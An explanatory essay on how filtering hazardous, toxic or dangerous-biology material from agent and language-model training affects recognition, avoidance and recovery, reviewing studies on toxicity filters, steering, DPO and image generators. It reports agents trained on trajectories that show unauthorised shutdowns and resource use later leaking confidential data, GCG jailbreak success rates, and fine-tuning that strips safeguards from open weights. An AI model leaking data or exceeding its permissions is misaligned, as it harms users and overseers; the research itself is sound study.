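# Robustness costs of filtering hazardous or unpleasant experience out of agent training

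## What is removed from an agent's training, and what the removal could cost

An AI agent is a system that takes in observations, such as camera images or the contents of a computer screen, and chooses actions in response. Developers train most agents on records of past behaviour. They commonly filter, or screen, these records before training, removing items such as crashes, spills, insults, instructions for making weapons, and attempts at a task that ended badly. To do this, they usually use a classifier, a separate program that scores each item, and exclude any item whose score passes a chosen threshold.

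Developers may filter two kinds of experience out of an agent's training. Hazardous experience is training material in which something dangerous, harmful or mistaken happens, whether the agent or someone else causes it. Unpleasant experience is material that people find offensive or distressing; the term does not imply that the agent suffers. The two overlap, and a filter built for one can easily remove some of the other. The agent may still encounter a crash or an insult when people use it. Experiments are needed to show whether it then copes worse than an agent that trained on such material, and the answer may differ between a chatbot and a car.

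### How agents learn from trajectories

An agent's experience comes in trajectories, which are recorded sequences of observations and actions, each from one attempt at a task (an "episode"). A household robot's trajectory might start when the gripper closes on a cup and end when the cup stands on a shelf, with a camera image and a set of motor commands for every fraction of a second.

Training uses many trajectories to produce a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. The policy is usually a neural network. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the history h of everything observed and done so far and the task g. The most direct way to get such a policy is imitation learning, which trains the network to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. The standard version,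 behaviour cloning, adjusts the network to maximise the sum of log π(a | h, g) over all recorded steps. This raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did at each step, whether or not the action was a good one.

A policy cloned from demonstrations depends heavily on what they contain and on their coverage, meaning how much of the range of situations the agent meets in use also appears in the training data. Zhu points out that small mistakes can also carry the agent into situations that the demonstrations barely contain, where it makes more mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead tries actions, and training strengthens the ones that led to reward. Developers can screen the trajectories from these attempts too.

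Language models learn in a similar way from text. During pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment (a "token") in a large corpus. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers filter data at both stages, and the timing may matter because a network can lose something it had learned once its training data no longer contains it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

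Until recently, somebody had to perform every trajectory or run a simulator that engineers had written by hand. A world model, which learns to predict what will happen after a given action, can now serve as the simulator. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) further trained a video-generating model on recordings of a robot under human remote control. Given a starting image and a written instruction, the model produced a video of the robot carrying out the instruction. A second network estimated the motor commands that would account for the movement between frames. The video and estimated commands together make a trajectory that no robot performed. On RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, the team generated up to 333 times as many trajectories as there were human demonstrations, and the trained policy's success rate kept rising with the logarithm of the number of generated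 trajectories.

The supply of simulated environments has grown since. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that simulates interactive worlds in real time, and *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) describes systems that turn a written prompt into a new training environment on demand. For software agents, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates the computer environment. The paper reports that training against deliberate disturbances in this simulation helped agents with edge cases that training in real environments could not cover. So a developer with a world model can add hazards as well as leave them out.

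Nobody can check that much generated material by eye, so production pipelines screen it automatically. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026), for instance, replays every generated robot trajectory in a physics simulator and discards the physically inconsistent ones before training any policy on the rest.

### What a screen looks like, and the reasons for having one

Screens for text and screens for agent trajectories can differ in how finely they grade. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, built a text classifier called Celadon that scores each passage from 0 to 3 on violence and on four kinds of discrimination. The developer then decides what to do with passages at each level of severity. For trajectories, the screener is often another language model that reads the whole attempt and passes or fails it. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a project that trained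 agents to delegate work to other agents while granting them only the access they needed. A language model judge rejected 1,542 of the project's 4,413 trajectories, leaving 2,871 for training. The recorded faults included 895 wrong or incomplete results but only 129 violations of protected files. The rest were trajectories that looked unnatural or never really used the intended skill, and one trajectory could have several faults. A second judge, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same verdict as the first on 91 of 100 sampled trajectories.

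One reason developers give for screening is that the agent may copy what it sees, which is essentially what behaviour cloning trains it to do. An agent can also learn harmful behaviour beyond the actions it is shown. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, trained the language model Llama 3.3 70B on about a thousand artificial tool-use trajectories, some of which showed an agent shutting down other programs or using resources without permission. In a separate test scenario, the model leaked confidential information in 4.6% of runs before this training and 24.9% after it, although the trajectories were not designed to show leaking.

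Other material is illegal or offensive, and the developer does not want to hold or reproduce it. This concern also applies to generated experience. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a filter on user prompts to NVIDIA's video world models. If a prompt falls under violence, weapons, suicide, child sexual abuse material, hatred or one of several other headings, the system returns an error message and makes no video. A hazard blocked this way is missing from the training data, as it would be if someone had deleted it afterwards.

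Developers also filter out low-quality data, because garbled text and botched attempts can make a model worse at everything. In their survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) find that filtering for quality usually improves language models even though less data remains. They also cite an experiment in which very aggressive filtering lowered performance on a wide range of tasks.

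### Four abilities that could suffer

It helps to split "robustness" into four abilities that an agent might lose, since an experiment that measures one may reveal little about the others.

Recognition means identifying a situation, text or action as hazardous. Avoidance means staying out of hazardous situations. Prediction of consequences means forecasting what will follow from an action, including one that goes wrong. Recovery means returning to a good state from a hazardous or mistaken one.

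Suppose a robot learns to carry a glass of water across a kitchen by copying demonstrators who always moved slowly and kept well away from the edge of the counter. It will avoid most accidents out of habit, and may do so without being able to recognize a dangerous grip in a photograph. A second robot might have a vision system that recognizes a tilting glass as dangerous with great accuracy, but if that system isn't connected to the arm, the robot will keep tilting the glass. A third might have a good world model, which predicts that the glass will slide out at this angle and break on the floor, yet have no practised movement for the half-second after the slide begins. Conversely, a clumsy robot might be poor at avoiding slips but excellent at recovering from them, dropping the glass on every trip and catching it every time.

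The four also seem to need different data. Careful demonstrations may be enough for avoidance, as with the first robot. Prediction requires some evidence of how things fail. *WMPO* (2025), which trains robot policies inside a world model, reports that a model trained only on expert demonstrations could not simulate failures. Recovery requires examples that start from a bad state, or enough trial and error for the agent to find its own way out. If that is right, the same filter could damage recovery while leaving avoidance intact, and a test that counted only accidents under normal conditions would miss the damage.

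### What filtering does to the training distribution

Let p(x) be the probability of drawing episode x from the original data, s(x) the classifier's hazard score for that episode, and t the threshold. Training after screening draws from a new distribution:

p′(x) = p(x) / Z if s(x) < t, and p′(x) = 0 otherwise.

Z is the total probability of the episodes that score below the threshold, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. So p′(x) is proportional to p(x) where the score is below the threshold, and zero elsewhere. The remaining episodes keep their relative frequencies.

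The trouble could come from episodes where p′(x) = 0. Training minimises an average error over episodes drawn from p′, and these episodes have zero weight in that average. Suppose two policies behave identically in every episode that remains after filtering, but in a slipping-glass episode that the filter removed, one tightens the grip and the other lets go. Their training error is the same, so the data do not directly favour either policy.

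Training on ordinary episodes still shapes what the agent does in a slipping-glass episode, because the same network parameters produce its actions in both. A policy that learned to grip harder when a heavy pan shifts may handle the glass correctly. Or it may have learned a rule that works only while the glass is upright, which no episode left in training would expose.

*DreamGen* contains an example of each outcome, although its gap arose because nobody had recorded the missing behaviour, not because of a filter. Jang and colleagues trained a policy for a humanoid robot on nearly 2,900 recordings of picking things up and putting them down. The policy generalised little to 14 new behaviours in familiar surroundings, such as opening a microwave or ironing a shirt. It averaged 11.2%, and part of that was credit for merely grasping the object. The video model had also seen this robot only picking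 and placing objects, but it had learned from a huge stock of internet video too, and that broader experience let it generate plausible recordings of the new behaviours. A policy trained on those recordings averaged 43.2%. A filtered agent's ability to fill a gap may likewise depend on whether related material survives elsewhere in its training.

### A worked example

Real classifiers miss some hazardous episodes and wrongly remove some safe ones, so filtering rarely removes all hazardous experience. If 5,000 of a developer's 1,000,000 episodes are hazardous, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly removes 2% of the safe ones will leave 250 hazardous episodes and discard 19,900 safe ones.

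| | Before screening | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous episodes | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 |
| Safe episodes | 995,000 | 19,900 | 975,100 |
| All episodes | 1,000,000 | 24,650 | 975,350 |
| Hazardous share | 0.5% | 19.3% | about 0.026% |

Screening reduced the share of episodes containing a hazard from one in 200 to about one in 3,900. It discarded only 2.5% of the data, and roughly four out of five discarded episodes contained no hazard.

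The 250 surviving hazardous episodes are the ones the classifier scored as safe, so they will tend to be subtle or odd, and plain cases such as a glass falling off a counter may have vanished altogether. The discarded safe episodes are probably unrepresentative too, since a classifier is most likely to err on things that resemble its target. For the kitchen robot, these could be near misses, where someone handled a glass well despite being close to the edge. Text classifiers make this type of error too. Arnett and colleagues tried an existing toxicity classifier on historical documents and found it overly sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army", and to passages with many capital letters.

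### Whole episodes, single steps, and copying

A hazardous episode is seldom hazardous from start to finish, although the example treats it as one item to keep or delete. The robot may lift the glass, lose its grip, steady the glass against its other hand and carry on. Deleting the episode removes both the slip and the recovery, which may be the only demonstration of recovery the developer has. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a computer's command line, raises this problem with pipelines that keep only successful attempts. Some projects design their filters to keep recoveries. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), for example, accepts trajectories with errors as long as the agent recovers and reaches a verified result.

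Deleting only the bad step leaves a gap in the record, so the robot appears to steady a glass that never slipped. It may also fail to remove the bad influence. When Dixit had a model delete every harmful step from the artificial trajectories and trained on what was left, the leaking rate was 24.6%, practically the same as with the harmful steps included. Trajectories that were harmless from the start gave 15.5%, so a good part of the increase had nothing to do with harmful intent in the data. The comparison used only one base model and one test prompt, which is weak evidence for a general rule about deleting steps.

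Another option is loss masking, which lets a model see a bad action during training without being trained to produce it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, applied this to text by labeling each token as high-risk or low-risk. High-risk tokens contribute nothing to the training loss but stay visible as context, so the model still has to use them to predict the low-risk tokens that follow.

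They tested this on a harmless task, teaching a model facts about invented authors without teaching it to write their names. After ordinary training, the small language model OLMo 1B gave a name in 34.3% of its answers and got 28.2% of the answers fully right. With the names masked, it gave a name in 4.1% of answers and got 20.8% fully right, compared with 3.5% for a model with no training on the authors. Masking prevented most of the copying and preserved most of the knowledge, though accuracy fell. For the robot, a developer would mask the motor commands that let the glass slip and train normally on the ones that steadied it.

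### The confound of dataset size

Filtering also shrinks the dataset, which confounds any comparison between a filtered agent and an unfiltered one. If the filtered agent does worse, the cause may be the missing hazards or simply the smaller amount of data. In the worked example, the dataset shrinks by 2.5%, which is probably harmless. The judge in *From Procedures to Permissions* removed 35% of the trajectories, a large enough loss that it could matter regardless of what they contained.

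The simplest remedy is to remove the same number of episodes at random and train a third agent on the rest. In the worked example, randomly removing 24,650 episodes would leave about 4,877 of the 5,000 hazardous ones. This dataset would be the same size as the filtered one but contain almost twenty times as many hazardous episodes. *From Procedures to Permissions* includes a test of this kind, in which random selection produced worse agents than filtering by the judge. In that test, then, the choice of trajectories mattered even when their number was the same.

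Filtering also changes the mix of the remaining text, as well as the amount. Arnett and colleagues note that blocking pornographic web pages also reduces the amount of LGBTQ+ text and of text in African American English. A model trained on the filtered data might then do badly on those kinds of text for reasons unconnected with pornography. Wang and colleagues addressed both problems in their experiments on toxic text. They swapped Reddit posts into a training run of fixed length, about four billion tokens, and added a comparison model that received only the non-toxic sentences from the same posts. They measured recognition by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The non-toxic Reddit sentences did not improve AUROC, while training that included the toxic ones did, so the gain is hard to attribute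 to familiarity with Reddit.

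## Toxicity filters and the ability to detect toxic text

Filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data makes a language model less likely to write abuse, but it may also make it worse at recognising abuse, which matters for content moderation and public chatbots. The Reddit experiment by Wang and colleagues changed only the last four billion tokens of pretraining. Two years earlier, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) had filtered whole pretraining corpora in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, and later work on the question usually starts from their results.

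### Filtering C4 at five thresholds

Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. The models differed in the age, sources, quality or toxicity of their training text. For the toxicity experiments, they used two public corpora: C4, a large scrape of English web pages, and the Pile, which mixes web pages with books, research papers, computer code and other material. They scored each document with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that was trained on human judgements of forum comments and rates toxicity from 0 to 1. They removed every document above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest, repeating this for thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. For C4 they also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

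The team fine-tuned every model on labelled examples from each detection task before testing it. The Social Bias Frames task is to judge whether a post is offensive. Toxigen consists of machine-written statements about 13 demographic groups, some hateful and some harmless. DynaHate contains posts that people wrote over several rounds to fool a hate-speech detector, and the team used rounds 3 and 4. To measure toxic generation, the team prompted the models and scored their continuations with Perspective API.

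| Documents removed from C4 | Data kept | Detection, average change | DynaHate round 4 | Toxigen | Toxic generation, average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 (inverse) | 92.2% | +1.4% | 85.7 | 91.4 | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 84.2 | 91.1 | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 83.4 | 91.3 | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | 83.9 | 90.6 | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | 82.8 | 90.5 | −23.8% |
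| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | 81.9 | 90.5 | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | 75.6 | 90.2 | −52.1% |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation and lowered detection by 5.2%. Nearly all of the detection loss came from DynaHate, where scores fell by 6.9 points in round 3 and 8.6 in round 4. Scores fell by 1.8 points on Social Bias Frames and 0.9 on Toxigen. A few thousand labelled examples may be enough to teach a model to recognise plain insults, but posts written to evade detectors may use allusion and odd phrasing that a model learns only from broad pretraining data. Longpre and colleagues did not test that explanation.

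Most of the losses in detection are small. Compared with no filter, a threshold of 0.5 reduced detection by 1.8% and toxic generation by about a third, a tradeoff many developers would accept. Detection dropped steeply between 0.5 and 0.3. On the Pile, the 0.3 threshold reduced detection by only 2.7%, but it also reduced toxic generation less, by 31.1%.

These figures are also noisy. The team pretrained each model only once, and the paper reports different scores for the unfiltered C4 model in two places: 91.2 and 93.1 on Social Bias Frames, and 89.0 and 87.4 on DynaHate round 3. A gap of a point or two on one test set therefore means little, but the 8.6-point fall on DynaHate round 4 is much harder to attribute to chance.

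The strictly filtered model still lagged even after all the models had supervised fine-tuning on the task used to test them. A company that filters heavily and plans to teach moderation later may therefore not recover all of the ability to detect toxic text. The experiments don't show whether the gap would be larger or smaller in a model that receives only a written instruction to spot hate speech.

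Of all the toxicity settings, the inverse filter produced the model that detected toxic text best, and Longpre and colleagues recommend it to anyone building a model for moderation. It removed only the 7.8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, so the share of toxic text in what remained rose by a factor of just 1.08. I would expect such a small change to have little effect, but the same model also improved by 1.7% on question answering unrelated to toxicity. The removed documents may have been poor training text, such as lists and boilerplate, in which case removing them would also explain part of the gain in detection.

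### Missing toxicity or missing text

The strictest filter also discarded 39% of C4, and Longpre and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a random 61%. Some of their other experiments help separate the effect of removing toxic text from the effect of training on less text. A quality filter that removed more than half of C4 raised detection by 1.8%. On the Pile, leaving out all code and mathematics (19% of the data) made almost no difference to detection, while leaving out books (7%) lowered it by 1.3%. Books contained more profane and toxic language than any other source. The amount of text alone can't explain that pattern, although books differ from code in many ways besides toxicity.

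An older experiment provides better evidence. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 with much stricter Perspective thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. They measured its loss, the average error in predicting the next token, separately for clean and toxic documents. The 0.2 filter kept 85% of the documents. It raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.33 on the cleanest documents and from 2.62 to 3.16 on the most toxic. An unfiltered model less than a third of the size had a loss of 2.55 on the clean documents and 2.91 on the toxic ones. The filtered model was therefore far better than the small one at predicting ordinary text but worse at predicting toxic text, whereas a general shortage of data would have hurt its predictions of both.

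Welbl and colleagues also tested how well a filtered model detects toxic text, which is different from predicting it. They trained a toxicity classifier on the internal representations of the model with the 0.05 filter, which had kept only 22% of C4. The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.73, 0.05 lower than with the unfiltered model. They call this drop modest, which is fair given how much data the filter removed.

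*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes the size-matched comparison that Longpre and colleagues left out, though in very small models and without a detection test. Toxic sentences made up 3.39% of the corpus. Deleting them slightly lowered general performance and considerably lowered measured social bias. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences lowered performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much. This fits the view that shrinking the corpus slightly reduces general ability, while removing toxic text specifically changes how the model handles toxicity and prejudice. If so, the smaller corpus may well explain the 2.7% drop in ordinary question answering under Longpre and colleagues' strictest C4 filter, as they suspected, but it does not explain most of the DynaHate loss.

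### What else a toxicity filter removes

Toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless text by or about minorities, and pretraining filters pass these mistakes on to the model. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering raised their model's loss on every group of texts they examined, but unevenly. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, while the filtered models did worse on those about women. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, widening a gap already present in the unfiltered model's loss (5.53 against 4.77). Only 0.07% of C4 documents are in African-American English, so a filter that wrongly removes some of them shrinks an already very small share.

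The same classifier errors distort the measurement of toxic output. Perspective API scored some texts from Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered model above 0.5, and 30.2% of those texts contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most high-scoring texts from strongly detoxified models harmless. Longpre and colleagues used Perspective API both to filter the training data and to judge the output, so some of the 52.1% fall in toxic generation could reflect fewer harmless mentions of minorities. Their detection results don't have this problem, because the labels came with the test sets.

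Human raters confirmed that filtering reduces toxicity. When Welbl and colleagues prompted the models with tweets, filtering lowered the average human-rated toxicity of the continuations from 0.11 to 0.02 for African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for white-aligned English. Each figure is based on 100 samples.

Filters differ in which group's mentions they remove most often. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over samples of web text and counted how many mentions of known people each one removed. The list of banned words used to filter the original C4 corpus removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed by this list and the other toxicity filters, so part of the gap comes from text the filters were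 meant to catch. Perspective API, at a threshold of 0.8, removed only 0.11% to 0.13% of mentions in every group compared.

They also found that the classifiers disagree about what is toxic. Of the sentences flagged by the classifier used to build the Dolma corpus, a second popular tool flagged only 35.8%. Results about "toxic text" therefore depend partly on the classifier, and a developer who uses a different filter may see a different loss.

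### Why toxic text might make a model easier to clean

Longpre and colleagues' results seem to force developers to choose between a model that recognises abuse and one that doesn't produce it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that post-training removes the need to choose. They expected toxic pretraining text to give a model a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which developers could then find and suppress.

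The argument concerns the geometry of a network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers often find that a concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the feature is more strongly present the further the activations lie along that direction. A network usually represents more features than this space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Pushing the activations along one direction therefore also disturbs other features.

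Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length one, its entanglement is

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

the largest overlap with any other feature. A value of 0 means that the feature stands at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it shares a line with one of them. Take three features in a flat plane. Spread evenly, they lie on lines 60 degrees apart, and each has an entanglement of 0.5. Suppose instead that two of them lie 20 degrees apart and "toxicity" lies 80 degrees from both. The crowded pair now has an entanglement of 0.94, but toxicity has only 0.17, so a developer could turn it down with little effect on the rest.

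The team used a toy model to test whether more data produces this kind of separation. They generated training sequences from three Markov chains, simple random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. The chains shared four symbols but followed different rules, which gave 12 features for a tiny transformer to fit into four dimensions. With N features in M dimensions, the highest entanglement among them can't fall below √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), here about 0.43. The measured average was around 0.8. The team then made one chain rarer than the others, as toxic text would be in a filtered corpus, and trained ten networks at each level of rarity. When the chain was scarce, its features were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell to the common average as the chain's share of the data grew.

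For their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text from the C4 dataset plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for its abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models at each level. Adding 4chan posts increased the total training text from 20.1 billion tokens to as many as 25.7 billion, but a check at equal numbers of tokens found little difference in general knowledge.

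As the 4chan share rose, the models became steadily better at saying whether a Toxigen statement was toxic. They were given four examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, so the direction of Longpre and colleagues' result holds in that setting too. The team also fitted a linear probe to each of the models' attention heads, the small units that pass information between tokens. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input and separates two classes with a flat boundary; if it succeeds, the network must already represent the distinction in an accessible form. On average, probes on the 25% model were about one percentage point more accurate than probes on the clean one (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The difference is small, but the 25% model also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate, and steering uses those heads.

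### Steering the models away from toxicity

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it writes, without retraining it. Li and colleagues shifted the activations of 30 selected attention heads along the direction associated with non-toxic text at every step of generation, using weak, medium and strong shifts. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common post-training method that raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one. Perspective API scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, where a rise means the treatment has damaged the model's general language ability.

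| Treatment | 4chan share | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 0% | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Medium steering | 10% | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
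| Strong steering | 10% | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 0% | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Without steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model. Under weak steering it was less toxic, scoring 16.25 on Toxigen against the clean model's 36.30, with almost the same loss.

Strong steering gave the most striking toxicity scores but also raised the loss considerably. At a loss of 3.23, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens at each step, compared with 14 before steering. It is fairer to compare models at similar loss, such as the 10% model under medium steering (2.85) and the clean model under strong steering (2.88). The 10% model is far less toxic on Toxigen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33), so its advantage at this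 level of loss depends on the test. Li and colleagues had fitted their probes on Toxigen statements, so if the steering directions came from those probes, Toxigen is the less independent test.

The DPO results don't have this problem, and I find them more convincing. With 10% 4chan text, DPO lowered the Real Toxicity Prompts score to 13.02, less than half the clean model's 29.67, and the loss differed by only 0.02. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains only on good answers, gained much less from the toxic text, with the Toxigen score going from 39.27 to 37.62. Perhaps a method has to train against bad answers to benefit from a model's clear concept of them.

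Adding more toxic text helped only up to a point. Under steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan and rose at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's level. With DPO, the best share was 10% or 15%, depending on the test, and 20% was worse. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment, and their work does not suggest that 10% would be right for other models or kinds of toxic text.

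They also attacked the models with GCG, an automated method that uses a model's internals to search for prompts that make it misbehave. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 harmful requests with the clean model and 82% with the 10% model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. With 200 requests, chance alone could produce the gap between the two steered models, and the 10% model's lower rate came with the high loss described above.

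### What is known about larger models

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to repeat the 4chan experiment in a larger model. The models in that experiment and in Longpre and colleagues' are tiny compared with those people now use, so the results can't settle how filtering would affect a large model. A large model might learn enough about abuse from news reports, novels and whatever the filter missed for the deficit to disappear. Or it might make better use of rare toxic text, and so lose more when that text is filtered out.

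Wang and colleagues ran the closest independent test, also using a model with a billion parameters. About 212 million tokens of Reddit posts, 5% of the final training stretch, were enough to improve recognition of toxic text, and they repeated each condition three times. Their comparison with non-toxic sentences from the same posts helps separate toxicity from informal forum style, which the 4chan experiment couldn't do because it had no non-abusive forum text. Wang and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, improved recognition in all their models, including the one that had seen no Reddit text. Normal post-training may therefore restore some of the ability lost to filtering.

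*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested a related question across a wider range of model sizes. It compared training on raw web text with training on five filtered versions that selected for English, lack of repetition and general quality. The team started from a pool of about 670 million tokens, and the models made many passes through the data. At the smallest size, 15 million parameters, training on raw text never matched the results from most of the filtered versions. From 330 million parameters upwards, it gave better results than all five after enough training. Larger models could evidently learn something from the low-quality text without being harmed by it. This suggests that shrinking the corpus harms general ability more as developers gain computing power and run short of new text. The study provides little evidence about toxicity, since none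 of the five filters targeted it and the team measured only general ability.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining and found that they could still align the resulting models on medical topics. This is some evidence against Li and colleagues' argument, which implies that a model should be hard to control in an area it has never read about. Medical text differs from abusive text, but the result shows that filtering a subject out of pretraining doesn't always make a model hard to control on that subject later.

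### The case for filtering

The strongest recent support for filtering comes from research on image generation. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images, such as those showing violence, nudity or self-harm. They gave each model 9,000 prompts meant to elicit unsafe images and 1,000 harmless prompts, and used classifiers to judge the results.

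With about eight million training images, the share of unsafe outputs rose with the share of unsafe training images at every step:

| Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% |

Four classifiers with different definitions of "unsafe" produced nearly the same pattern, so the result does not rely on a single judge, which is a weakness of much of the work on text. On harmless prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe regardless of the training data.

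The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs when mixed into eight million images and 26.2% when mixed into one million. Removing the unsafe images had no measurable effect on image quality. Filtering also reduced unsafe outputs in a model three times as large, from 19.7% to 16.3%.

These results are consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that untreated models became more toxic with more toxic data. Friedrich and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on a small set of attractive, entirely safe pictures. Unsafe outputs increased in every model, most of all in the one with the cleanest pretraining, where they rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. But the ranking stayed the same, and models with cleaner pretraining were still safer. Li and colleagues saw the ranking reverse, but that required a treatment aimed at reducing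 toxicity, or at least at improving answers. Friedrich and colleagues' fine-tuning was aimed only at making the pictures more attractive.

This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. Steering happens while the model runs, so a user with the weights can switch it off. The 10% 4chan model then goes back to a Toxigen score of 49.5, worse than the clean model's 41.4. Users can't switch off filtering this way, which Friedrich and colleagues give as a reason to prefer interventions during training for open models. A company that keeps its weights private and controls every stage of post-training has more freedom to use toxic data as Li and colleagues suggest.

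But filtering did not make the image generator safe. When the team discarded every picture that any of the four classifiers flagged, the model still produced unsafe images for 13.6% of the prompts. The rate was 23.1% when they trained it on filtered photographs and other real web images instead of synthetic ones. Friedrich and colleagues think the model can assemble an unsafe scene from parts that are individually harmless. They did not test whether filtering made the models worse at recognising unsafe pictures, so their finding that it did not reduce quality doesn't cover the ability that Longpre and colleagues found it weakened.

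The effect also varied by subject. Sexual content and nudity closely tracked the share of unsafe training images, but hate and self-harm showed no significant relation to it. A model needs training images of naked bodies to draw one, but it can compose a humiliating scene from ordinary people and objects. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a similar difference in language models, where filtering seems to give lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxicity. This is possibly because a model can build an insult from everyday words, but needs specific facts from its training data to describe a laboratory procedure.

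## Filtering out dangerous biology

Developers filter out text about biological weapons to keep the model ignorant of the subject, although the same ignorance would be a defect in a content moderator. The filter could still reduce robustness, because the model may fail to recognise dangerous requests and may lack harmless knowledge that doctors and vaccine researchers need.

The main experiment is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at the non-profit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They were concerned about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. A few hundred steps of further training can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining. The team expected a model to be much harder to corrupt if it had never learned the dangerous material.

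### A keyword list and a classifier

Their filter has two stages. In the first, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on risky topics, and a simple text search looked for those terms in every training document. More than 90% of documents passed this search and needed no further review. In the second, a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, read the documents containing two or more of the terms and decided which were about the unwanted subject, so a news story that only mentions pathogens could stay in the training data. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

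The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. For most of that training, the keyword list was the only filter used for the two main filtered models, and it removed 8.4% of documents. The team used the classifier for only one of them, in a final stage of 50 billion tokens. They repeated some documents once for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

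The team tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless biology that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that hides the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text.

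The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on common sense, reading comprehension, school and college biology, and 53 other academic subjects. The team left virology and medical genetics out of the biology test because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio, so the results don't show whether filtering hurt performance on the harmless subjects closest to the removed material.

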